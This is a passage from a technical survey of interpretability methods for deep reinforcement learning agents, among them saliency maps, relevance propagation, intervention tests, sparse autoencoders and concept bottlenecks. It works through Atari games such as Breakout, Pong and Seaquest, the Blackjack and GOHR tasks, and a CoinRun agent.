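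Cluster 7 is their best evidence against a grouping by pixels. A bug in the emulator sometimes lets the ball pass through an unfinished tunnel. These states formed their own cluster, with values as high as those of the other tunnel clusters. This suggests a grouping by what is about to happen in the game, although a network that responded only to a ball above the wall would produce the same result.

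The more solid findings came from comparing the network's value estimates across labelled states. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers, the estimates varied with the oxygen level and the number of enemies. They did not rise when a diver was within reach or already on board. This fits the agent's poor score of about 5,000, against about 100,000 for human experts, since the game awards points for divers only once six are on board. In Pac-Man, states with a visible bonus box worth 100 points had low values. Training had clipped that reward to 1, so the box gave the agent no more reward than an ordinary pellet.

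Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, argue that because Atari games have fixed scenes, nobody can tell whether states cluster because they look alike or because they mean the same thing for play. They also found that the layout of a t-SNE map changed drastically when they halved the number of states from a CoinRun agent or changed the random seed. They instead used games whose levels vary, and trained a small network alongside the agent to learn a fixed two-dimensional map. Fifteen human evaluators mostly agreed that the resulting clusters were interpretable. But the extra training terms also pull the agent's own activations into tighter clusters, so the method partly creates the groups it displays.

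Maps of states can also be drawn without using the network. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, collected agents from seven algorithms on 55 games and drew t-SNE maps from the console's memory, which is only 1,024 bits and contains the true state of the game. Because the memory encodes the game in the same way for every agent, all of the agents can be plotted on one map. In Seaquest, the map showed that two quite different algorithms ended up in the same part of the game, with mediocre results, while a stronger one played in a different part. These maps summarise behaviour well, but they don't show how the networks produce it.

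### Gradients and blurred patches

Heatmaps address only which parts of a given screen affect a given output. They are now very common. Saulières lists 32 papers on saliency maps for agents, 15 of which get the map from an attention mechanism, a part of the network that weights regions of the input. For networks without attention, one of the two main methods uses gradients and the other uses perturbations.

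Let $f(x)$ be the output of interest, for instance the highest Q-value on screen $x$. The gradient method gives each pixel $p$ the score

$$S_p = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_p}\right|,$$

the rate at which the output changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. One backward pass through the network gives the scores of all pixels at once. Zahavy and colleagues drew such maps for their DQNs and found high scores on the digits that display the player's points. They had a reason to care about this. Clearing both walls in Breakout earns 896 points, but the best agents of the time stopped at about 450, just after the first wall. The second wall looks the same as the first except for the displayed score, so a network that relies on the digits may treat it as unfamiliar. Zahavy and colleagues suggested training an agent without those pixels, which would have tested the idea,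 but left the experiment to others.

A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes in brightness, but the ball in Breakout moves by whole pixels, so brightness changes in large steps. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) illustrates the practical problem with an actor-critic agent whose policy gradients were too small to see until multiplied by 250. Grad-CAM, a variant that works from a convolutional layer, highlighted both the ball and the paddle for the policy, but with the sign reversed.

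Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, proposed blurring a patch of the screen instead. Let $I$ be the screen, $A(I)$ a blurred copy, and $M$ a mask that is close to 1 around position $(i,j)$ and fades to 0 further away. The altered screen is

$$\Phi(I,i,j) = I \odot (1-M) + A(I) \odot M,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Near $(i,j)$ the result is blurred, and elsewhere it is the original. The network runs on both versions, and the saliency of the position is

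$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(\Phi(I,i,j)) \rVert^2,$$

where $\pi_u$ is the list of scores that the network converts into action probabilities. The same formula with the value estimate in place of $\pi_u$ gives a second heatmap, for the critic. Greydanus and colleagues computed it at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes about 250 runs of the network per screen.

Suppose the scores for left, stay and right are 2, 1 and 0. Blurring the ball changes them to 1, 1 and 1, so the saliency at the ball is ½(1 + 0 + 1) = 1. Blurring a brick changes only the last score, to 0.1, so the saliency there is 0.005. But a blur that raised all three scores by 1 would give a saliency of 1.5, higher than for the ball, without changing the action probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. The method also assigns no saliency to a plain black area, however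 much the network relies on its being empty, because blurring leaves the area black.

Greydanus and colleagues applied the method to actor-critic agents with a memory that carries information from one screen to the next. They reported that the Breakout agent entered a "tunneling mode" within a single frame, when the far left of the wall became salient for the critic. It stayed salient for the next 70 frames. In their pictures of training, the critic's saliency also moved to the upper left corner, while the actor's settled on the ball and paddle. This suggests that the tunnel affects how much reward the agent expects, but it doesn't show that the agent aims at the tunnel.

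They also tested the method on a case with a known answer. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded an expert agent's move, then trained two sets of agents to copy the expert, one with these hints and one with random hints. The two sets looked the same in play, but in all three games the heatmaps of agents with real hints highlighted the hint pixels. Thirty-one students then judged which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. The share that picked the agent trained with random hints rose from 35.5% to 58.1% when they saw the heatmaps as well as the game. So the method can find a strong, isolated cue that was planted. A tunnel is a harder case because it is an arrangement of missing objects, and nobody knows in advance whether the network uses it.

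### Relevance maps for Breakout and Video Pinball

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a third kind of heatmap, which divides the output itself among the pixels. The method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the Q-value of the chosen action and passes it backwards. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, each unit $i$ that feeds into it receives a share in proportion to its contribution $z_{ij}$:

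$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

If a unit has relevance 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, it passes 1.5 to the first and 0.5 to the second. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the Q-value.

Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six DQNs on Breakout, saved each one 200 times during training, and ran all the saved versions on the same recorded screens, so any change in the heatmaps came from the weights. The ball gained relevance first, and the paddle gained it a few training epochs later. After about 40 epochs, relevance began to move to the cleared parts of the outermost columns, and this shift levelled off around epoch 80. Lapuschkin and colleagues interpret the shift as the point at which the networks learned to build tunnels. In a smaller network that never learned to play well, the tunnel never gained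 much relevance.

But when Lapuschkin and colleagues drew gradient maps for the same six networks, the tunnel got no weight. They consider relevance maps clearer and explain that the gradient peaks where the ball would have to be to change the Q-values most. This is a reasonable explanation of the difference, but it doesn't establish that the tunnel matters to the network. The tunnel's relevance also depends on a technical choice. The tunnel is made of black pixels, which have the value 0 and contribute nothing to the next layer, so under the usual rule they would receive no relevance. To avoid this, they used a different rule for the lowest layer that ignores the pixels' values and distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights.

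Their Video Pinball agent is a more convincing case. It scored above human level without using the flippers, the two levers meant to keep the ball in play. Instead, it nudged the table just gently enough to avoid the penalty for tilting it. It first steered the ball four times through a passage that awards an extra ball, then moved to the other side and collected points there indefinitely. The heatmaps put almost no relevance on the flippers. A log of the agent's button presses would be enough to show that it doesn't use them, but the heatmaps also suggest that its other choices don't depend on them. One could test this by erasing the flippers from the screen.

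In Breakout, the same DQNs sometimes lost the ball when few bricks were left and never pressed the button that serves a new one. In the sequence that Lapuschkin and colleagues show, the paddle is stuck against the right edge and the network keeps choosing "right". This failure can be explained without a heatmap. The agent has no memory beyond its last four frames, so when nothing on the screen changes, the network receives the same input and makes the same choice forever. During training, one action in ten was random, so a random press eventually served the ball.

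### Moving the tunnel

By 2019 researchers had published many explanations based on heatmaps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) checked how well supported these were. Among 90 papers they found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, which made 46 claims in total. All 46 equated salient regions with what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also included inferences about what the agent had learned or why it acted as it did. Only three of the claims came with any additional evidence. One of the three was about a Ms. Pac-Man agent that seemed to have memorised its route. When the researchers put an extra pellet right beside the route, the agent went past without eating it.

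Some other claims would be hard to test at all. Zahavy and colleagues wrote that the network noticed a diver in Seaquest but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could count against that. They recommend that a claim name the salient concept, the representation the agent has supposedly learned, and the behaviour that results. For Breakout, such a claim would be that bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there.

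To test such claims they distinguish three kinds of intervention.

| Intervention | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Pixels only | Blurring a patch of the screen |
| Semantics-preserving | Pixels and game state, but not the concept in question | Mirroring the wall, so that the tunnel is on the other side |
| Fat-hand | Pixels, game state and, unintentionally, the concept too | Moving the player's character, which also changes its distance from every enemy |

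Blurring and similar methods produce screens that the game could never generate, and the network's output on such screens may mean little. Atrey and colleagues instead used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which a researcher can edit the game's state and have the game render the screen from it. They trained an actor-critic agent on Breakout and chose a position where saliency on the tunnel was high. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the saliency should follow the tunnel when it is moved.

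When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall of bricks, the saliency pattern did not reappear at the new tunnel, even when they mirrored the ball and paddle too. Saliency on the tunnel weakened when they shifted the bricks to the left and grew when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left as well did not make the pattern symmetric. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on location, so high saliency after a tunnel appears does not prove that the tunnel caused it.

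The network's design makes this less surprising. Convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere, but the layer after them has separate weights for every position, so what it learns about a gap on the left does not carry over to a gap on the right. An agent that always digs on the same side also gets little practice with the other. Mirroring preserves the concept "tunnel" but not "tunnel on the left". The experiment is therefore evidence against the agent recognising tunnels in general, but the agent may still have learned a strategy for one place.

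It also leaves the original claim about DQN open, because the agent was an actor-critic network and the Breakout experiment measured only saliency. The hypothesis was partly about where the agent sends the ball. A direct test would start a DQN from the mirrored position, let it play, and record whether it sends the ball to the new tunnel, the old tunnel's location, or neither.

### The score and the enemies in Amidar

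Atrey and colleagues did measure how the agent played in Amidar, a game in which the player walks along the lines of a grid and avoids enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to track where it was on its route. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with a random number just as often, fixing it for the whole game, and starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

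All four changes altered the rewards the agent collected, typically because it died early, but the saliency of the score over time stayed close to the original. In the object-based maps, which mask whole objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The highest figure for any of their three saliency methods was 0.29, which corresponds to about 8% of the variance. (The paper's text calls all but one of the object-based correlations insignificant. Its table shows the reverse, with only the fixed score above the usual threshold.)

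Atrey and colleagues present this as a failure of saliency, and the heatmaps did fail to show how the agent would respond. But they correctly marked the digits as important, since the agent played differently when only the digits changed.

The other Amidar hypothesis was that enemies become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to watch for nearby ones. Across 1,000 frames of normal play, object-based saliency showed no consistent relation to distance. In the blur-based maps, all five enemies were more salient when closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32, which is consistent with the hypothesis. But when Atrey and colleagues intervened by moving the enemies, the correlation became indistinguishable from zero for four of them and weakened to −0.13 for the fifth. Most of the original correlation must have come from something else that varied with distance during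 normal play, perhaps the player's location on the board.

### Saliency as a source of predictions

Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps as an exploratory tool, to find hypotheses that other experiments then test. The maps seem useful for this. Greydanus writes on a project page that the team guessed the strategies of their three best agents before seeing any heatmaps, and that the heatmaps contradicted every guess. The new interpretations could still be wrong, but the team probably wouldn't have thought of them from watching the games.

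Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned the recommendation into a procedure. They added up the relevance on each object, averaged it over a fixed set of screens, and compared the results across many agents. On Breakout, they trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. DQN and its variant QR-DQN ended with about 60% of their relevance on the bricks, while the two actor-critic methods, A2C and PPO, ended with about 20%. Gradient and perturbation maps also showed that the two DQN types relied more on the bricks.

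This leads to a prediction that could have failed: changing how the bricks look should hurt the DQNs and spare the others. Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks and measured the relative change in reward,

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{changed}} - r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}}.$$

For DQN and QR-DQN it approached −1 during training, an almost complete collapse, while for A2C and PPO it stayed near 0. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks as a control made no measurable difference to any of the four agents. Atrey and colleagues would call this a distortion, since it changes only pixels and not the game state. Unlike their Breakout test, however, it includes a measurement of behaviour.

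They did the same with reward in a version of Pong with two balls. In one variant the second ball earned nothing, and in another the agent got a reward for hitting it. In trials where an agent could reach only one ball, it mostly went for the one with more relevance, even when the balls' colours were swapped. Agents trained with the unrewarded ball still gave it some relevance and sometimes played it. Their scores alone would not have revealed this wasted effort.

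A DQN might respond to the moved tunnel quite differently from the A2C agent that Atrey and colleagues tested, because A2C is one of the two algorithms whose play barely depended on the bricks' appearance. Beylier and colleagues established that DQNs rely on the bricks, but not whether they use the tunnel or some other property of the bricks.

All of these tests evaluate a heatmap by its consequences, because nobody knows the true computation inside a trained network. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, built a system whose true computation is known. They rewrote the Atari console so that gradients can be computed through it, and checked that it reproduces 64 games pixel for pixel. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the plain gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero everywhere, because the cannon's position is a whole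 number and doesn't respond to tiny changes. A heatmap made from this gradient would wrongly show the joystick having no effect. After Maier and colleagues replaced the jump between positions with a smooth approximation, the whole gradient for "right" fell on the cannon.

A DQN has no such whole-number step between its input and its Q-values, so this error would not occur inside one. Maier and colleagues have not yet studied a trained agent. Doing so would bring back the original difficulty, because they would know the console's wiring but not the agent's.

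## Pong and Ms. Pac-Man: naming a network's parts, or building the agent from named concepts

A heatmap of a Pong screen can highlight the ball and the paddle, but it can't show a relation between them, such as "the ball is above the paddle, so move up". Some researchers have looked for such relations by fitting a readable program to the agent's play. Others have labelled the units inside a trained network, or built agents that make decisions only through named concepts.

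### A program that imitates a DQN

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen and scores a point when the other misses the ball. The first player to reach 21 points wins, so the final score (the agent's points minus the opponent's) lies between −21 and 21.

Penkov and Ramamoorthy (2017), in *Explaining Transition Systems through Program Induction*, recorded a DQN during a single game and searched for a short program that would make the same moves. A separate detector supplied the positions of the ball and the two paddles, and the program could add, subtract and scale them. The search started from an empty program. In each round it took the best candidate so far, replaced one part with a function call, and tuned the numbers in the resulting candidates by gradient descent. It ranked each program $\rho$ by

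$$f(\rho) = C(\rho) + L(\rho),$$

where $L$ adds up the differences between the program's moves and the DQN's, and $C$ grows with the size of the program. A lower total is better. The winner emerged after 38 rounds, or about two minutes.

The runner-up was a proportional controller, a rule that moves the paddle in proportion to its vertical distance from the ball:

$$\text{move} = k\,(y_{\text{ball}} - y_{\text{paddle}}).$$

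The best program gave the paddle's position a slightly larger coefficient than the ball's. Penkov and Ramamoorthy interpret this as damping and conclude that the DQN had learned the paddle's dynamics. That seems doubtful, because damping opposes speed and the program received only positions. The larger coefficient mainly shifts where the paddle comes to rest. With coefficients of, say, 1 for the ball and 1.05 for the paddle, the paddle would stop at a height of about 95 when the ball is at 100.

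Over 100 games the program averaged 11.1, compared with 18.9 for a DQN and 9.3 for a human player. The program summarizes the policy well for its length, but it doesn't explain the network, since a different computation could produce the same moves. Penkov and Ramamoorthy also chose the variables. If two of these rise and fall together throughout the recorded game, a program using either one will fit about equally well.

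Newer methods of this kind have the same limits. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) learn logical rules from an agent's behaviour and measure, for each action, how closely the rules match what the agent does. A user has to define the terms used in the rules.

### Logical labels for single neurons

In *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) studied the neurons inside the network. They used two tasks much simpler than Atari games, Blackjack and a simulated spacecraft landing. In Blackjack, the player tries to get close to a total of 21 without going over, and can either "hit" (take another card) or "stick" (stop). The DQN received three numbers: the player's total, the dealer's visible card, and whether the player had an ace that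 could count as 11.

Jiang and colleagues first wrote simple yes-or-no statements about the state, such as $P_{17}$ for "the player's total is 17" and $D_7$ for "the dealer shows a 7". They sampled 10,000 states and recorded, for each neuron in the second hidden layer, the states in which its activation was above zero. They then compared these states with the ones in which a statement was true. If $A$ is the set of states where the neuron is active and $C$ the set where the statement holds, the score is

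$$J = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|},$$

the number of states in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Suppose a neuron is active in 50 states and a statement is true in 48, with 47 in common. Then 51 states are in at least one set, and the score is 47/51, or 0.92.

A single statement rarely fits well, so the method combines statements with "and", "or" and "not". It keeps the ten best formulas, combines them again, and stops at a length of five. For neuron 28 it arrived at

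$$P_{17} \lor P_{18} \lor P_{19} \lor P_{20} \lor P_{21},$$

where $\lor$ means "or". In words, the neuron is active when the player's total is at least 17. The table gives this neuron and four others, with the weights that connect them to the two Q-values.

| Neuron | Best formula, in words | Score | Weight to "stick" | Weight to "hit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Total is 17 to 21 | 0.92 | 0.371 | 0.157 |
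| 17 | Dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 | −0.195 | −0.083 |
| 6 | Total is not 9, 10 or 11 | 0.89 | 0.078 | −0.189 |
| 13 | Total is 6 to 10 | 0.79 | −0.811 | −0.352 |
| 60 | Total is 20 without a usable ace, or 21 against a ten | 0.60 | −0.148 | −0.268 |

The scores are hard to judge without a baseline. Neuron 6's formula is true of most hands, so a neuron that was active nearly all the time would also score well on it. A search through so many formulas will also find some decent matches by chance, and running the search on an untrained network would show how good those are. Since the player's total is one of the inputs, neuron 28 needs little more than a threshold to detect 17 or more, whereas a Pong network would have to compute the gap between ball and paddle from pixels.

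To test the labels, Jiang and colleagues changed the game state. In blackjack, with a total of 20 against a dealer's 9, neuron 28 had a value of 2.04 and the agent chose to stick. When they changed the total to 14, the value fell to −1.03 and the agent chose to hit. In the landing task, moving the spacecraft from right of centre to left of centre switched off a neuron linked to the left engine, and the agent fired the main engine instead. They conclude that the labels capture the network's decision-making logic.

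But any competent player sticks on 20 and hits on 14, and changing the hand can affect all 64 neurons in the layer. A test of neuron 28 would keep the hand at 20 and set only that neuron to zero. Based on the weights, this would directly reduce the advantage of "stick" over "hit" by 2.04 × (0.371 − 0.157), or about 0.44. Whether the move would change depends on the other neurons. Jiang and colleagues did not report such a test.

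### Sparse autoencoders on agents

Labelling one neuron at a time works badly if each neuron responds to several unrelated things. This can happen when a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate these features.

DuPlessie (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, trained a sparse autoencoder on a Ms. Pac-Man DQN with 880,000 parameters. The player eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase her, and eating a power-up lets her eat the ghosts for a short time. The DQN had learned basic tactics, such as fleeing from nearby ghosts and heading for a power-up when chased.

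The autoencoder rewrote the 512 activations of the last hidden layer as a combination of 2,048 features. On each screen it kept the $K$ largest feature values and set the rest to zero. Features in this layer are convenient to study because the Q-values are weighted sums of its activations, $Q = Wh + b$. If the autoencoder approximates $h$ by $Dz$, then

$$Q \approx WDz + b,$$

and column $j$ of $WD$ lists how much feature $j$ raises or lowers the Q-value of each move. A researcher can therefore describe a feature both by the screens on which it is active and by the moves it favours.

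DuPlessie's feature 55 was active when Ms. Pac-Man was heading for the power-up in the bottom left corner. It discouraged turning round and somewhat favoured moving up. Feature 1410 also favoured some directions over others, but it was active after Ms. Pac-Man had died, when no move could earn anything.

DuPlessie (2025), in *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models*, found that almost 80% of the features were dead, meaning never active, which is more than earlier work on language models would suggest. That left a little over 400 live features, fewer than the layer's 512 neurons. Across the 24 DQNs compared, the best players consistently had 400 to 550 live features. In language models, fewer dead features usually indicate a better model, but in these DQNs, beyond a certain point, they were associated with worse play. The relationship was loose, accounting for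 about a third of the variation.

DuPlessie suggests that the game may need only about 400 features, that DQNs may avoid superposition, or that the autoencoders may generalise badly. If DQNs avoid superposition, a sparse autoencoder has little advantage over studying the neurons directly, and in one Sokoban agent single channels did work better than autoencoder features.

Neither of DuPlessie's presentations reports an intervention. The weights already determine how removing feature 55 would change the Q-values on a given screen, but not whether the agent would stop collecting that power-up over a whole game, or whether the description of the feature holds on screens DuPlessie didn't look at.

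*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where the experimenter knows what the agent has to work out. In the Game of Hidden Rules (GOHR), the agent sees nine objects of various shapes and colours and sorts them into four buckets. One of two rules is in force, and the agent is told only whether the game accepts each move.

| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
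|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The two rules disagree about every shape, so the result of the first move shows which rule applies. The agent, a transformer that also received up to eight earlier rounds as input, often began with a move that fits rule 2 and switched to rule 1 if the game rejected it. Some autoencoder features matched this strategy. One was active at the start of episodes, when the agent put a circle into bucket 1. These moves succeeded about half the time, as expected for a guess between two rules. Another was active when the agent put a square into bucket 2, which was consistently correct.

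Tan and colleagues also measured how well the features covered simple concepts, such as "the agent chooses bucket 2". For each concept, they grouped the features that were right at least 80% of the time when active. At least one of these was active in every decision where a bucket concept applied, and in 78.5% of decisions where a shape concept applied. But when any feature in a bucket's group was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51% of the time, because the false positives of many features add up. Full coverage of the buckets is also to be expected, because a network has to represent its choice of bucket just before it outputs that choice, and an extra loss term trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's action preferences.

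The features for guessing and switching are more interesting, but Tan and colleagues did not alter them either. One could turn on the square-to-bucket-2 feature before the first move and see whether the agent now opens with rule 1.

### Probes of networks that predict the game

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) changed activations in IRIS and DIAMOND, two world models trained on Breakout and Pong. World models predict the next screens of a game so that an agent can practise on the predictions. A separate policy network, which Zhang did not study, chooses the agent's moves.

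Zhang fitted linear probes to predict object positions and the score. The table gives the Breakout results as $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

| Probe trained on | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
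| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The paddle and the score are as easy to decode from the pixels as from the networks, so only the ball results suggest that the networks made anything easier to decode. In IRIS, most of this improvement comes from the image encoder, which already reaches 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position. The transformer that predicts the next screen adds 0.02. The pixel baseline may also be too weak. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about −0.5, a sign that they overfitted, and a better-fitted probe might decode the ball's position from the pixels too.

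Zhang intervened on IRIS by shifting the activations in one layer along the direction that a probe had found. Larger shifts changed the network's predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the network uses the direction, but larger shifts in almost any direction would change the predictions more. The evidence would be stronger if the predicted ball moved to the position the new activations represent, and random shifts of the same size didn't move it there. Even this would explain only the simulator, since the policy network might use quite different information to choose actions.

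### Agents with named layers

The methods so far look for concepts in a network that is already trained. A concept bottleneck instead forces every decision to pass through concepts that people have defined in advance. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built such agents for nine Atari games and called them SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. A decision goes through three steps:

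$$\text{screen} \rightarrow \text{objects} \rightarrow \text{relations} \rightarrow \text{action}.$$

The first step lists the objects with their properties, such as type, position, previous position, size and colour. The second computes fixed functions of these properties, such as the distance between two objects or the velocity of one. The third is a small neural network trained with rewards, which Delfosse and colleagues then convert into a decision tree. In Skiing, a reader can follow the tree's branches to see that the agent steers right because its horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

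A user who disagrees with a decision can remove an object, a property or a relation and retrain the agent without it. Delfosse and colleagues call such an agent guided. In some games, guidance also included extra rewards, such as one in Kangaroo for moving towards the young kangaroo the player has to rescue. The table compares the agents' average scores in five of the games with those of ordinary convolutional networks trained with the same algorithm, PPO, for the same 20 million frames.

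| Game | SCoBot without guidance | Guided SCoBot | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 |

The bottleneck didn't limit these agents' performance, though 20 million frames is a short training run. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, trained ordinary PPO agents for 200 million frames and got 13,525 points in Kangaroo. That score may not mean much, because Delfosse and colleagues found that ordinary agents stayed at the bottom punching monkeys, which earns more points than the rescue, while the guided SCoBots completed the level.

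### The hidden opponent in Pong

Delfosse and colleagues found that the decision tree of an unguided Pong agent compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 0.996, so an agent can return the ball by lining up with its opponent.

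To check whether ordinary agents did the same, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Ordinary networks and unguided SCoBots that had played well fell to the level of random play. The ordinary agents' importance maps had looked normal, highlighting the ball and both paddles, as expected for an agent that watches the ball and aims past its opponent. The maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important but couldn't show what the agent used it for, a limit that saliency maps also had in Breakout. The researchers then deleted the opponent from the SCoBots' list of objects and trained them again. The new agents could play with the opponent visible or hidden.

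The opponent is never invisible during training, so part of the collapse could be a reaction to an unfamiliar screen. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues ran a better test by editing the console's memory so that the opponent stayed visible but stood still whenever the ball was flying towards the agent. DQN's score dropped from 19 to −15 and PPO's from 18 to −15. IMPALA, an actor-critic agent with a more complex network, dropped only from 9 to 6, so not every agent depends so heavily on the opponent. People who had practised the normal game did better against the motionless opponent.

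These results also weaken the case that the program Penkov and Ramamoorthy found explains how their DQN plays. The program tracks the ball, but in ordinary play a program that tracked the opponent's paddle would have fitted almost as well, and the DQN tested later evidently relied on the opponent. Penkov and Ramamoorthy's DQN may have been different. Recording it against a motionless opponent would have shown which program fitted it better.

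In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on several kinds of input and found that agents don't need named concepts to avoid this shortcut.

| Input | Normal Pong | Motionless opponent | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pixels | 21 | −4.4 | Not reported |
| Pixels with everything but the objects blacked out | 21 | 20 | 21 |
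| List of named object properties | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

The agents that received named properties failed completely, while those that received a cleaned-up picture were hardly affected. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues suggest that the picture helps because convolutional filters favour objects that are close together, and the ball is the object that touches the paddle. The benefit was inconsistent in other games. In Pong, at least, named concepts are neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding the shortcut. They did give Delfosse and colleagues a way to notice the shortcut and a simple way to remove it.

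### The cost of supplying concepts

Somebody has to provide the objects and relations, and so far that has been easiest in games whose internal state is accessible. The SCoBots received their objects from OCAtari, a tool that reads the console's memory, rather than finding them in the pixels. Delfosse and colleagues simulated a worse detector by removing 5% of the objects and shifting the rest by a few pixels, and performance fell noticeably only in Kangaroo. Ms. Pac-Man is harder because a list of objects leaves out the maze. Somebody would have to add concepts for corridors and routes before the agent could reason about them.

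The choice of relations matters too. Without the relation layer, the decision trees did worse in six of the nine games. For agents that kept a neural network as their last step, removing it hurt performance only in Seaquest, since a network can compute distances from its inputs. But some of the concepts are then unnamed and inside a network again.

Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, automate part of the work by choosing a small set from a bank of candidates. Their bank for Pong has 228 yes-or-no concepts, made by applying thresholds to positions and speeds. They measure how different two states $s$ and $s'$ are for the purposes of a decision by

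$$D_{s,s'} = \max_a |Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)|,$$

the largest difference in the Q-value of any action, and look for concepts that tell apart the states for which $D$ is large. They also prove that the resulting agent loses at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ in value, where $\epsilon$ is the largest $D$ between states that the chosen concepts fail to tell apart. With $\gamma = 0.99$ this is 20,000 times $\epsilon$, too loose to be of practical use.

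People or a language model still have to supply the concept bank, and the method would probably not have caught the shortcut in Pong, because in normal play the opponent's height distinguishes states almost as well as the ball's height does. The agent also needs accurate values for the concepts it uses. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, Raman and colleagues found that concept detectors with 85% accuracy limited the agent to a score of 43 out of 100, while detectors with 95% accuracy allowed a score of 77 with only three concepts.

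A bottleneck also doesn't guarantee concepts that a person can understand. The Go-playing agent in *Prism* (2026) assigns each position to a concept identified only by a number. Playing random moves in the 15.4% of positions assigned to concept C16 cut the agent's win rate against the program GnuGo from 100% to 51.8%. This shows that the agent's choices in those positions matter, but random moves in that many positions might lower the win rate by a similar amount whatever C16 stands for.

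A SCoBot's decision tree explains only that SCoBot. The tree led Delfosse and colleagues to suspect that ordinary Pong networks follow the opponent, and tests with the opponent hidden supported this. But the tree contains none of an ordinary network's weights, so it can't show which filters detect the opponent's paddle or how the paddle's position reaches the output.

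## CoinRun: image-classifier methods applied to an agent

By 2020, researchers could find filters in an image classifier that detect a dog's ear or a car's wheel, and measure how much those filters contribute to the classifier's output. That year, a team applied the same methods to an agent that plays CoinRun, a side-scrolling platform game. The player runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and chasms with lava at the bottom to collect a coin at the far end of the level. The game generates each level at random, so an agent can't memorise a route and has to recognise a buzzsaw wherever it appears.

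### The agent

The team trained an actor-critic network with PPO for about two billion time steps. The network receives a single colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and has no memory. Since one image doesn't show motion, the game displays the player's horizontal and vertical speed as the shades of two grey squares in the top left corner. Enemies have white trails, which presumably show which way they are moving.

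The network has five convolutional layers, with 16 filters in the first and 32 in each of the others. These are followed by two fully connected layers and then ten outputs (one for the value and nine for the actions). The team simplified a standard design with 12 convolutional layers to make it easier to interpret. Using fewer layers seemed to help most, because the object detectors then ended up in one layer rather than scattered over several. This simplification makes the agent a favourable case for these methods.

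The only reward is a fixed bonus for getting the coin, and the discount factor is 0.999 per step. The value therefore estimates the probability of finishing the level, reduced slightly for each step the agent still needs. A value of 95% could mean that the agent is certain to get the coin in about 51 steps, or that it is about to reach the coin but has a 5% risk of dying first. The trained agent fails on fewer than one level in 100.

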